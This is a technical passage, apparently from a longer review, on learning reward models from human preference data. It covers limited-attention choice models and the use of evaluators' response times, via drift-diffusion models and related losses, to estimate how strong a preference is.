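Most developers would nevertheless conclude from a 99% win rate that A is better. Cattaneo and colleagues describe an assumption that justifies such conclusions, which they call being *attentive at binaries*. It uses a threshold φ between 1/2 and 1, and requires for every pair that

μ({a, b}) ≥ [(1 − φ)/φ] × the larger of μ({a}) and μ({b}).

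If A's share then exceeds φ, evaluators prefer A to B. If they considered A alone more than φ of the time, the assumption would require them to consider both responses more than 1 − φ of the time, and the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. So they consider A alone at most φ of the time, and if A's share is higher than φ, they must sometimes choose A after considering both.

| Threshold φ | Considering both must be at least this common, relative to the more common single response | Lowest possible share who consider both | Highest possible share who consider only the same response |
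|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Equally common | 33% | 50% |
| 2/3 | Half as common | 20% | 67% |
| 0.8 | A quarter as common | 11% | 80% |
| 0.9 | A ninth as common | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | No minimum | 0% | 100% |

The share of evaluators who consider both responses is lowest when they overlook each response equally often. At φ = 1/2, for example, a third consider both, a third only A and a third only B.

With a threshold φ of 1/2, any response that wins more than half the time counts as the better one. At φ = 2/3, it must win more than twice as often as its rival. In the five-option simulation, the better option won 83% of its pairs, so any threshold below that would have placed the best option correctly. The assumption also lets us infer preferences when every choice obeys regularity. If A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and A and C tie, any threshold below 2/3 gives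 the order A, B, C.

The proof uses only part of the assumption, namely that evaluators do not consider the same response alone more than φ of the time. For short responses, this is plausible even at φ = 1/2, because evaluators in PreferRead probably ignored the rejected response completely in less than 16% of trials. But that is an average, and the assumption has to hold for every pair. It could fail when one response is a short paragraph and the other is several pages long.

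A cycle in the inferred preferences can show that the threshold φ is too low. In Manzini and Mariotti's example of a consistent evaluator, a beat b 62% of the time, b beat c 53% of the time and c beat a 53% of the time. At φ = 1/2 these figures imply a cycle, so the test correctly rejects that threshold. Raising φ to 0.55 removes the cycle, and the only remaining conclusion is that the evaluator prefers a to b. The test cannot detect that a threshold is too low when neglect doesn't produce a cycle.

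### When evaluators have different preferences

So far, all evaluators have shared one ordering. If they disagree, the majority choice can be wrong even when they are attentive at binaries. In the earlier example of a reversed reward gap, 5% of evaluators considered only A, 45% considered only B and 50% considered both. This satisfies the assumption at φ = 1/2, because 50% is more than 45%. B still won 55% of the time, although 80% of those who considered both preferred A.

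A safe threshold for this case follows from the share equation, π(A) = m_A + m·s. If evaluators who consider both responses are evenly divided, then s = 1/2 and A's share is

m_A + m/2 = (1 + m_A − m_B)/2.

Any higher share means that most of them prefer A. A developer who is confident that m_A exceeds m_B by at most d can therefore trust a win rate above (1 + d)/2. This threshold is 55% if d is 10 percentage points and 70% if d is 40.

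Kashaev and Aguiar extend the random attention model to groups in which each person has their own ordering and attention rule, but the mix of preferences is the same for every menu. If the choices obey regularity, any mix of preferences could have produced them. If removing B lowers A's share, they conclude that A cannot be everyone's worst option, which is much weaker than concluding that everyone prefers A to B.

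The earlier proof gives a slightly stronger result when applied separately to each group of evaluators with the same ordering. In a group that prefers B to A, nobody considers both and chooses A, so removing B cannot lower A's share there. Any fall must come from groups that prefer A to B. If A's share falls by 10 percentage points when B is removed, at least 10% of evaluators prefer A to B, though the other 90% may prefer B.

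Kashaev and Aguiar also show how to calculate the largest and smallest possible fraction of people who would have done better if they had considered the whole menu. For only six options, the calculation uses a matrix with about 1.8 million rows and 4.4 million columns, which took 74 minutes to construct. To apply it to a preference dataset with thousands of distinct responses, researchers would first have to group the responses into a few types.

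### The lottery experiment

The best test of these models on people with different preferences is the lottery experiment in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, final version 2023). The paper tests random utility as well as the attention models, and concludes that random utility cannot explain the choices.

The options were five lotteries and a default, a certain payment of 12 tokens. Each person chose either from one menu of all five lotteries or from two menus that split the five, so nobody saw the same lottery in two different menus. The researchers varied how much attention the lotteries required by replacing the prizes with sums. To work out a prize, people had to add and subtract five two-digit numbers in the hardest condition and three in the middle one. The easiest condition required no arithmetic. Each person faced the same menus in all three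 conditions. The default appeared first, already selected, and never required arithmetic.

People took the default more often when the sums were longer. They were also more likely to choose a lottery that came immediately after the default, especially at high cost, which suggests that some people looked no further. The 2019 version reports these *p*-values, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as a rejection:

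| Model | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Random utility, with expected-utility preferences | < 0.002 | < 0.002 | < 0.002 |
| Logit attention, with expected-utility preferences | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Independent consideration, with expected-utility preferences | 0.02 | – | 0.27 |

(There is no separate figure for independent consideration at medium cost. Aguiar and colleagues reject it there because it is a special case of random utility, which they reject at the 10% level.)

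Unrestricted random utility fits the choices quite well at each level of reading effort, but fails when the levels are compared. The menus were the same at each level, so preferences should have been the same too. Random utility can fit the data only if the mix of preferences changes with the length of the sums, and the test of a constant mix rejects it with a *p*-value below 0.002. For logit attention, the *p*-value is 0.66. Changing the reading effort while keeping the options fixed revealed inattention that the choices at low or high effort could not show on their own. But logit attention is very flexible, with 31 free weights for five options, so its success is weaker evidence than the failure of random utility.

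The default also lets Aguiar and colleagues separate attention from preference. In their model, people take it only when they consider nothing else, so its share depends on attention alone. The same method would work for two responses if evaluators could choose nothing. Suppose they choose nothing 50% of the time when offered only A, 50% when offered only B, and 20% when offered both. Give the empty consideration set a logit weight of 1, so that the total weight for each menu is 1 divided by the share of evaluators who choose nothing. The total is 1/0.5 = 2 when only one response is offered, so {A} and {B} each have a weight of 1. When both are offered, the total is 1/0.2 = 5, which leaves 5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 2 for {A, B}. Evaluators offered both responses therefore consider both 40% of the time, only A 20% and only B 20%.

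If evaluators choose A 48% of the time and B 32%, then 28 of A's 48 percentage points come from evaluators who considered both. Those evaluators make up 40% of the total, so 28/40 = 70% of them prefer A, which gives a reward gap of 0.85. A reward model fitted to the raw choices would use A's 48/80 = 60% share and learn a gap of only 0.41.

The correction assumes that attention follows the logit rule, that attention is independent of preference, and that nobody chooses the default because they like it. The last assumption is questionable even in the experiment, because Aguiar and colleagues calculate that sufficiently cautious people would rank the default, a certain payment, above four of the five lotteries. Wei later estimated preferences from decision times in the same data, without relying on changes in the menu, and obtained broadly similar results.

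### When the reading order is known

Knowing the order in which people read can take the place of a default. *Attention Overload* includes a model in which people with different preferences work down a list, with some probability of stopping after each item. Under further conditions on the data, Cattaneo and colleagues can estimate how often people would have chosen each option if they had read the whole list. They applied the method to Wang and Zhu's data on travel choices and compared the results with participants' own rankings, which they had not used in the estimation. For all six pairs of options, the estimated share who preferred one to the other was statistically compatible with the share who reported that preference.

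The simplest case of this idea is two responses side by side. In an earlier example, 30% of evaluators read only the response on the left, and A won 86% of the time on the left and 56% on the right. If a developer knows that everyone starts on the left, the 30-point difference is the share of evaluators who stop there. A's 56% on the right comes entirely from the 70% who read both, so 0.56/0.70 = 80% of them prefer A. The developer can therefore recover the correct reward gap of 1.39 from pairs alone.

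This works only if evaluators are equally likely to read the second response whichever response comes first. If they are more likely to stop after A than after B, perhaps because A is longer, the two win rates are not enough to determine the three unknowns (two stopping rates and the share who prefer A).

### A ranking is not a reward gap

Most of these results identify only the order of preferences, but a reward model also has to learn how much better one response is than another. When everyone shares one ordering, choice frequencies contain no information about preference strength. An evaluator who slightly prefers A to B and one who finds B dangerous will make the same choices if they notice the same things. Varying the menu can show that both prefer A, but not that one preference is much stronger.

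The correct order of rewards is enough for best-of-N selection, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, training at τ = 1 makes A 1.1 times as likely as B when A's reward is 0.1 higher, and about 22,000 times as likely when it is 10 higher. Both gaps are consistent with evaluators preferring A.

If evaluators differ, the share who prefer A after considering both responses gives a reward gap through the Bradley–Terry model. Pairs can narrow this gap down if a developer is willing to limit the amount of neglect. Suppose that at most a fraction q of evaluators consider only A and at most q consider only B. The share equation gives s = (π − m_A)/(1 − m_A − m_B), where π is A's win rate. This is lowest when m_A = q and m_B = 0, and highest when m_A = 0 and m_B = q. The true reward gap therefore lies between

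ln[(π − q)/(1 − π)] and ln[π/(1 − π − q)],

with no upper limit once q reaches 1 − π.

| A's win rate | Gap the reward model learns | Possible gap if q = 5% | Possible gap if q = 10% | Possible gap if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.45 | −0.25 to 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 to 0.54 | 0.22 to 0.69 | 0 to 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.32 to 1.67 | 1.25 to 2.08 | 1.10 or more |
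| 90% | 2.20 | 2.14 to 2.89 | 2.08 or more | 1.95 or more |

A narrow majority can leave it unclear which of two responses is better. If 90% of evaluators choose response A over B, A is clearly better, but the data may put no upper limit on the gap in quality, because the 10% who chose B may never have read A. Even the exact share of evaluators who prefer A would measure the strength of their preference only on the Bradley–Terry assumption that larger differences in quality produce larger majorities. Without that assumption, 90% of evaluators could prefer A but each only slightly.

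## Response time as a measure of preference strength

Evaluators who choose the same response may differ in how strongly they prefer it, and their response times may reveal the difference. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of two people who would both rather have $40 in two weeks than $25 today. One decides in 5 seconds and the other in 10. The quicker one is probably more patient, because people tend to take longer when two options are close in value. Treating a quick choice as a sign of a clear preference assumes that the person considered both options.

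### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain the link between time and preference with the *drift-diffusion model*, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. An evaluator comparing responses A and B gathers noisy evidence and keeps a running total W. Evidence for A raises the total and evidence for B lowers it. The evaluator chooses A if the total reaches an upper bound b first, and B if it reaches −b first. After time t the total is

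W(t) = v·t + noise,

where the noise is a standard Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with an average of zero and a variance of t. The drift v measures how much better A is than B, and is negative if B is better. The bound b measures caution, since an evaluator with a higher bound waits for more evidence. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the choice probability and the average decision time:

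P(A) = 1/[1 + exp(−2bv)],

average time = (b/v)·tanh(bv), or b² if v = 0.

The function tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) is 0 at x = 0 and approaches 1 as x grows. If we count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average signed choice is P(A) − P(B) = tanh(bv). Dividing it by the average time cancels the tanh:

average signed choice ÷ average time = v/b.

This also follows directly from the total's average final value. The total always ends at b or −b, so its average final value is b times the average signed choice. The noise averages to zero, so the average final value also equals v times the average time.

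In the basic model, the choice and its time are independent, so choices of A and choices of B take equally long on average. But people's errors in hard tasks are often faster than their correct answers, so psychologists added random variation in the starting point. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, prove that the ratio is still v/b if the starting point varies around zero.

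With b = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Drift v | Share choosing A | Average signed choice | Average time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.995 | 0.332 | 3 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 1.000 | 0.167 | 6 |

When the drift v doubles from 3 to 6, A's share rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, but the average response time halves. The probability that evaluators choose A in all of 100 comparisons is 78% at v = 3 and 99.9% at v = 6. A developer who saw 100 unanimous choices could not tell the two cases apart, and minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss would widen the estimated gap between the options without limit in both. The developer could distinguish them using response times, because 1 divided by the average time is about 3 in the first case and about 6 in the second.

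*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* also includes formulas for how much each comparison contributes to an estimate of the drift v. For a single pair with a known bound b, a choice alone contributes b² times the variance of the signed choice, and a choice with its time contributes the average time. At v = 0.5 these contributions are 0.79 and 0.92, so timing the choice adds little. At v = 3 they are 0.0099 and 0.33, so one timed choice is as informative as about 34 untimed ones. At this drift, 100 timed choices would give an estimate of v with a standard error of 0.17.

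### What remains when developers ignore the times

The formula for P(A) is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2bv. If the drift is the difference between the values of the two responses, each response's reward is its value multiplied by 2b. With b = 1, a drift of 0.5 gives a reward gap of 1, and a drift of 3 gives a gap of 6.

Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of drift and bound. Three groups of evaluators could have identical choice frequencies and very different preferences:

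| Evaluators | Bound b | Drift v | Share choosing A | Reward gap | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 0.23 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 1 | 0.92 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0.25 | 73.1% | 1 | 3.70 |

The hasty group's preference is four times as strong as the cautious group's, but hasty evaluators make more mistakes, so a reward model learns the same gap from both. Time alone would not separate preference from caution either, because v/b is 16 times as large for the hasty group. Echenique and colleagues point out that a researcher can recover both preference (v) and caution (b) by combining the two estimates. Multiplying bv by v/b gives v². For the hasty group, v² = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so v = 1.

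### Inferring a preference when the noise is unknown

The Bradley–Terry and drift-diffusion models assume a particular kind of noise. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal a preference without such an assumption. In its model, A's value minus B's varies from one choice to the next. The person chooses A whenever this difference is positive and B whenever it is negative, and counts as preferring A if the average difference is positive.

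Choice shares show how often a person values one option above another, but not by how much. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. The person's taste for risk fluctuates, so the lottery's value minus that of the sure payment varies between −0.83 and 2.31. The person chooses the lottery only 40% of the time, but the difference averages 0.05 in the lottery's favour. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer that the person prefers the sure payment.

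For a group of evaluators, this definition of preference depends on how strongly people prefer a response as well as how many prefer it. A minority who find a response dangerous can outweigh a majority who slightly like its style. A developer who wants the reward model to follow the majority would need a different definition.

To use the times, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when the difference in value is larger, and that this relationship is the same whichever option they choose. Let F_A(t) be the fraction of choices of A that people make within time t, and define F_B(t) in the same way. Then A is at least as good as B on average if

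π(A)·F_A(t) ≥ π(B)·F_B(t) for every t.

In other words, if we stopped the clock at any moment, people would have chosen A at least as often as B.

The proof turns times into differences in value. Because larger differences produce faster choices, every time t corresponds to some difference k. The choices of A made by time t are those where the difference was at least k in A's favour, and the choices of B are those where it was at least k in B's favour. The condition therefore means that, for every k, a difference of at least k in A's favour is at least as common as one in B's favour. The average difference is the sum (strictly, the integral) over all k of

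P(difference ≥ k) − P(difference ≤ −k),

and if no term is negative, the average cannot be negative either. The proof never uses the exact relationship between time and value.

Here are two hypothetical pairs with the same final result, 60 to 40, in 100 comparisons:

| Choices made within | First pair: A | First pair: B | Second pair: A | Second pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
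| 20 seconds | 30 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 seconds | 50 | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In the first pair, A leads throughout (assuming it also leads between the rows), so evaluators prefer A. In the second pair, B leads early, and the data fit either preference. If choices within 10 seconds reflect a difference of 10 points and later ones a difference of 1 point, the average is (5 × 10 + 55 − 20 × 10 − 20)/100 = −1.15, in favour of B. If the quick choices reflect a difference of only 1.2 points, the average is +0.17, in favour of A.

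Under this condition, response times can cast doubt on a majority verdict but cannot overturn it, because "every t" includes the end of the experiment, when the majority's option is ahead. The condition gives no answer in the lottery example. When people have made only the choices with a difference of at least 0.8, the lottery leads by 20% of all choices to 6%, but by the end the sure payment leads by 60% to 40%.

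Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option always passes the test under the usual models, both when the noise is symmetric, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and when a drift-diffusion model generates the data. The drift-diffusion result also covers versions in which the bounds move closer together over time. The symmetric result still holds when response times include unrelated random delays, as long as differences of any size can occur. But they also prove that any choices and times from a single pair fit some version of their model, so a developer cannot use data from one pair to check whether quick choices reflect large differences in value.

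### What different assumptions about time reveal

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) generalises the result to show what choices and response times reveal about the distribution of value differences, given what a researcher assumes about how time depends on value. Its theorem lets the researcher pick any relationship that satisfies the assumptions, use it to convert the times into value differences, and check whether the resulting distribution has the property of interest. If switching to any other permitted relationship would preserve that property, the true distribution must have it too.

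| What the researcher assumes about how time depends on value | What choices and times can reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact relationship | The whole distribution of value differences |
| The relationship, except for its scale | Whether the average difference favours A |
| The same relationship for choices of A and choices of B | That the average favours A, if A leads at every moment |
| The same relationship in two different pairs | Which pair has the larger median difference |

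The third row is the earlier result of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, which guarantees the direction of a preference but not its size. A reward model that uses response time to measure preference strength needs a result closer to those in the first two rows, such as the drift-diffusion formula.

The last row makes it possible to rank responses that nobody has compared directly. Suppose that A and B have each beaten a third response, Z, in 80% of comparisons. Half of all comparisons is then 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of each response's wins. If evaluators made that share of the winning choices within 12 seconds for A and 20 seconds for B, the median difference from Z is larger for A. If the noise is symmetric, the median equals the average, so evaluators prefer A to B.

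People also differ in their general speed. Benkert and colleagues correct for this by dividing each person's response time by their time on a baseline question. The correction works if a slower person takes longer on every question by the same factor.

### Evidence that times track preference strength

Konovalov and Krajbich analysed choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing money. They estimated each participant's preferences from their choices, then calculated how close each decision was to indifference. In every dataset, people took longest when they were nearly indifferent.

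They also tested whether response times can be used to compare people's preferences when their choices are identical. In each domain, they took a few questions that most people answered the same way, kept only the people who gave that answer, and ranked those people by median response time. They then compared this ranking with the one based on all of the participants' choices. The rank correlations were 0.50 for risk, 0.59 for delayed payments, and 0.50 and 0.84 for two measures of fairness, with between 19 and 26 people in each group. A correlation of 0.50 is well above chance but leaves three-quarters of the variation in rank unexplained.

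The response time for even a single decision contained some information about preference strength. In one experiment, all 61 participants began by deciding whether to accept a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Among the 44 who declined, those who were more loss-averse tended to decline faster (the rank correlation between loss aversion and response time was −0.43).

Slow choices were also less stable. When participants faced the same gamble twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for the choices they repeated. The difference was smaller for delayed payments, with medians of 1.36 seconds for reversed choices and 1.17 seconds for repeated ones.

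Konovalov and Krajbich estimated preferences from response times alone. The drift-diffusion model's estimates had correlations of 0.36 to 0.57 with estimates based on choices. A simpler method, which assumed that people were indifferent in their slowest tenth of decisions, reached 0.44 to 0.71. The drift-diffusion model may have done worse because it has several other parameters, which are difficult to estimate without the choices.

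Other researchers have tested whether response times help predict new choices. Benkert and colleagues review an analysis in which 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with the same reference snack. Slightly more than 60% of these pairs passed the test that makes no assumption about noise. Assuming symmetric noise, the times and choices together gave a full ranking for each person, which correctly predicted about 80% of choices between the other snacks, compared with 74% for a standard logit model that used only the choices. When a person had chosen both snacks over the reference snack, or neither, only the times could rank them, and accuracy was about 65%.

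In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023) applied the same method to lotteries. In one dataset, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 each. The researchers ranked the lotteries from comparisons with a reference lottery and then predicted the remaining choices.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly, using times | 76% | 72% |
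| Choices predicted correctly, best standard model | 60% | 59% |
| Average error in predicted choice frequency, using times | 21 points | 26 points |
| Average error in predicted choice frequency, best standard model | 14 points | 19 points |

Response times gave much better predictions of which lottery people would choose, but they predicted how often people would choose it less accurately than the best standard model, which differed between the two datasets. Predicting frequencies also required assuming that the noise has the same shape in every pair. The frequency result matters because a reward model learns the size of the gap between two options from how often people choose each one.

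Response times may not account for all of the advantage in the first row. The standard models described each person's attitude to risk with one of two simple formulas, while the method based on response times could rank the lotteries in any order. A more flexible model without response times might have reduced the difference. The snack study, where the advantage was six percentage points, is a fairer test in this respect.

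These methods also need repeated choices. Participants in the lottery studies faced each pair at least 12 times under the same conditions. With one evaluator per prompt, as in HH-RLHF and PRISM, a developer would have to combine response times from different people reading different texts.

### Two assumptions about how evaluators spend their time

The laboratory results come from decisions that took one to three seconds on average. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, where a long response time could reflect careful thought rather than indifference. One weak indication that they extend to text comes from PreferRead, where evaluators who disagreed about a pair read about 7% more slowly than those who agreed.

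The assumption that people spend the measured time weighing the options becomes doubtful when the options are text. Drift-diffusion models allow for a fixed *non-decision time*, in which people take in the question before they start to decide. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that this time is known and the same for every pair, and reports that not knowing it made a negligible difference in its tests. That assumption is plausible for a choice between two snacks, but evaluators for HelpSteer3-Preference have about 1,000 words to read, and the number varies from pair to pair. In the example with v = 3 and b = 1, weighing the responses takes 0.332 units of time. If reading takes another 0.332 and the developer does not subtract it, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the preference appears half as strong as it is. Evaluators also form opinions while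 they read, so a developer could not simply subtract the reading time even if they knew it.

The other assumption is that evaluators consider both responses. In the basic model, the drift is constant and depends on the difference between the two responses, which an evaluator who has read only one cannot judge. Echenique and colleagues describe a variant, proposed by Krajbich and co-authors in 2010, in which the drift changes with the option a person is looking at. Using it requires knowing where people look, which total response time does not show. Without that information, a researcher cannot distinguish an evaluator who reads only A and chooses it at once from one who reads both and strongly prefers A. In Wei's model, the same quick choice is a sign that the evaluator may have overlooked B.

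## Reward models trained on choices and response times

In the drift-diffusion model, the average signed choice divided by the average response time equals v/b, where v is the strength of the preference and b is the evaluator's caution. Most preference datasets have too few choices for each pair to calculate these averages, so a developer needs a loss that lets the reward model combine both choices and times across similar responses.

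*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) studied *bandits*, in which an algorithm decides which pair to show next, so it could rely on showing the same pair repeatedly. It also assumed that an option's value is a weighted sum of known features. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that the earlier paper's guarantee for a pair holds as the number of comparisons of that pair grows without limit.

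### Learning the ratio from single comparisons

In 2025, Echenique and colleagues proposed a simple loss that does not need repeated comparisons of the same pair. Let z be the signed choice (+1 for A, −1 for B), let t be the time the evaluator took, and let g be the reward model's estimate of v/b for the pair. The loss for one comparison is

t·g²/2 − z·g.

Averaged over many comparisons, its slope is g times the average time, minus the average signed choice. The slope is zero when g equals the average signed choice divided by the average time.

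The loss never requires a ratio for a single comparison. This matters because averaging such ratios gives the wrong answer. Suppose A always wins, and half the choices take 0.2 units of time while the other half take 0.6. The average time is 0.4, so the correct ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5, but the average of 1/0.2 and 1/0.6 is 3.33.

Echenique and colleagues prove that the correct ratios minimise the average loss if the reward model is flexible enough to represent them. An error of e in g raises the loss by the average time multiplied by e²/2. An error of 1 raises the loss by 0.46 when v = 0.5 and by 0.17 when v = 3, so training fits close pairs more tightly than clear ones. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the estimation error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The same loss works with race models, in which evidence accumulates separately for each option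 and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. Race models can describe choices from more than two options.

The response times in the experiment came from laboratory choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A model fitted to 100 choices by each person predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and implied that people were more patient than their choices alone suggested. The model predicted the times themselves less precisely. About 95% of them fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a normal distribution, so the model probably overstated how much times vary.

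### A loss that tolerates poor estimates of time

Another approach is to estimate the average time for each pair first. Write T for this estimate. A developer could then choose g to minimise (z − g·T)², but any error in T would pass straight into g. Sawarni and colleagues correct for this with a rough first estimate of g, here called q, which can come from the choices alone. Their loss is

[z − (t − T)·q − g·T]².

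To see what the extra term does for a single pair, let g\* be the correct ratio and T\* the true average time, so that the average signed choice is g\*·T\*. The loss is smallest at g = [g\*·T\* − (T\* − T)·q]/T, and subtracting g\* gives

g − g\* = (T\* − T)(g\* − q)/T.

The error in g is now a product of two errors, so it is small when both are small and zero if either estimate is correct. Statisticians call this property *Neyman orthogonality*. Suppose g\* = 3 and T\* = 0.332, but both preliminary estimates are 20% too low. The simple loss gives g = 3.75, 25% too high, and the corrected loss gives g = 3.15, 5% too high.

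Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method is as accurate as if the developer had known the true average time for every pair. This holds even if the preliminary estimates improve slowly, as long as their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Adding response times to choices helps more when the reward gaps are larger. For a single pair with b = 1, raising the drift from 3 to 6 doubles the variance of the estimate that uses times, but multiplies the variance of the choice-only estimate by about 400.

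All the experiments used simulated choices and response times. In one, the true rewards for 2,000 pairs came from random neural networks, and the learner did not know the bound. In this table, *regret* is the value lost by taking the option that the reward model scores higher.

| Bound b | Squared error: choices only | Squared error: simple loss | Squared error: robust loss | Regret: choices only | Regret: simple loss | Regret: robust loss |
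|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

At the highest bound, the robust loss halved the squared error of the choice-only model but reduced regret by only 18%. Compared with the simple loss, it reduced squared error by 23% and regret by 3%. The robust loss therefore mainly helps estimate the size of the reward gaps, which matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N selection.

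Sawarni and colleagues also ran an experiment on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of images generated from text. They used an existing scoring model in place of evaluators and simulated choices and response times from its scores. The robust loss again had the lowest error and regret. A drift-diffusion model generated the response times in every test, so these results show how well the method works when its assumptions are true.

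### When evaluators have different preferences

Sawarni and colleagues assume that all evaluators share the same rewards. If they do not, the ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose every evaluator has a bound of 1, and that 70% slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) while 30% strongly prefer B (v = −3). The average drift is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.55, which favours B. The average signed choice is 0.7 × 0.462 − 0.3 × 0.995 = 0.025, so A wins 51% of comparisons. Dividing this by the average time, 0.7 × 0.924 + 0.3 × 0.332 = 0.746, gives a ratio of 0.03, which also favours A.

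The ratio fails because it weights each evaluator's drift by the time they take. People with strong preferences decide quickly, so their preferences count for less. Reward models trained with either the quadratic loss or the robust loss estimate this ratio, so they would have the same problem.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by giving each choice a weight w(t) that depends on its time. They prove that exactly one smooth function makes z·w(t) average v for every possible drift. The average of z·w(t) over all evaluators is then the average drift, even if each evaluator makes only one choice and nobody records who they are. The function is a ratio of two infinite series, which gives these values for a bound of 1:

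| Response time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

In the example, the weighted average is −0.55, which is correct. A minority with strong preferences can outweigh the majority, as in the definition of preference that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use.

The weights depend on the bound b, which the method estimates from the quickest choices. Even when a preference is strong, reaching a distant bound takes time, so very quick choices become rarer as b rises. The method averages exp(−λt) over the choices, where t is the response time. When λ is large, only the quickest choices contribute to this average. Minus the logarithm of the average, divided by √(2λ), approaches b as λ grows. But λ has to grow slowly with the number of choices, and the rule used in the experiments sets it at only 18 for 1,000 choices. With λ at 18, the formula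 gives 0.88 when the true bound is 1 and all evaluators are indifferent, even without sampling error. Combining the results for λ and 4λ removes almost all of this bias.

A developer can train a reward model that is linear in known features by using z·w(t) as the outcome in an ordinary regression. Echenique and colleagues prove that this recovers the average preference with enough data. In simulations, the regression's error kept falling as the data grew, while the Bradley–Terry model's error levelled off.

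They also tested the method on response times from the laboratory dataset used in the 2025 paper, which contains 13,793 choices by 98 people. Participants chose between a reward of 0.5 to 9.5 today and a reward of 10 after a delay of 1 to 365 days. The researchers removed the participants' identities, drew samples of up to 5,000 choices, and tried to recover the average trade-off between money and delay. The method's estimate was about 4 degrees from the right direction (a cosine similarity of 0.998), compared with about 6.5 degrees for Bradley–Terry (about 0.993 to 0.994).

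The benchmark in this test was the average of the participants' individual Bradley–Terry estimates. These estimates measure preference multiplied by caution, so if participants differed in caution, the benchmark was not quite the average preference that the method is designed to find.

### Ranking comparisons by time

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the response times. It groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as those by one evaluator. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from quickest to slowest and trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps between the two options when the choice was quicker.

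The loss applies the Plackett–Luce model to whole comparisons instead of responses. Let s₁ be the gap between winner and loser in a quick comparison and s₂ the gap in a slower one. A fixed score of zero goes at the end of the ranking, so that the loss also rewards putting each winner ahead of its loser. The probability of the observed ranking is

exp(s₁)/[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂)/[exp(s₂) + 1].

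If both gaps are 1, the loss (minus the logarithm of this probability) is 1.18. Widening the quick comparison's gap to 1.5 and narrowing the other to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.94. The same change raises the Bradley–Terry loss from 0.63 to 0.68. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated response times. Each training set had 50 comparisons, split into five groups with different response speeds, as if each group came from a different evaluator. This table shows the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 100 runs.

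| How the data were simulated | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7 | 82.1 | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 | 67.3 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 67.2 |

ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. The gain was smallest for the drift-diffusion model, where response times indicate preference strength less reliably. Ignoring differences in speed made the results worse than not using times at all, and using uninformative times made them worse still.

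### A test with times recorded on AI responses

Kaufmann and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 evaluators compared 10,461 pairs of AI responses. It includes four verdicts per pair and the time evaluators spent on each comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on one randomly selected verdict for each pair, and repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data. They ranked comparisons two at a time, matching them by evaluator and text length.

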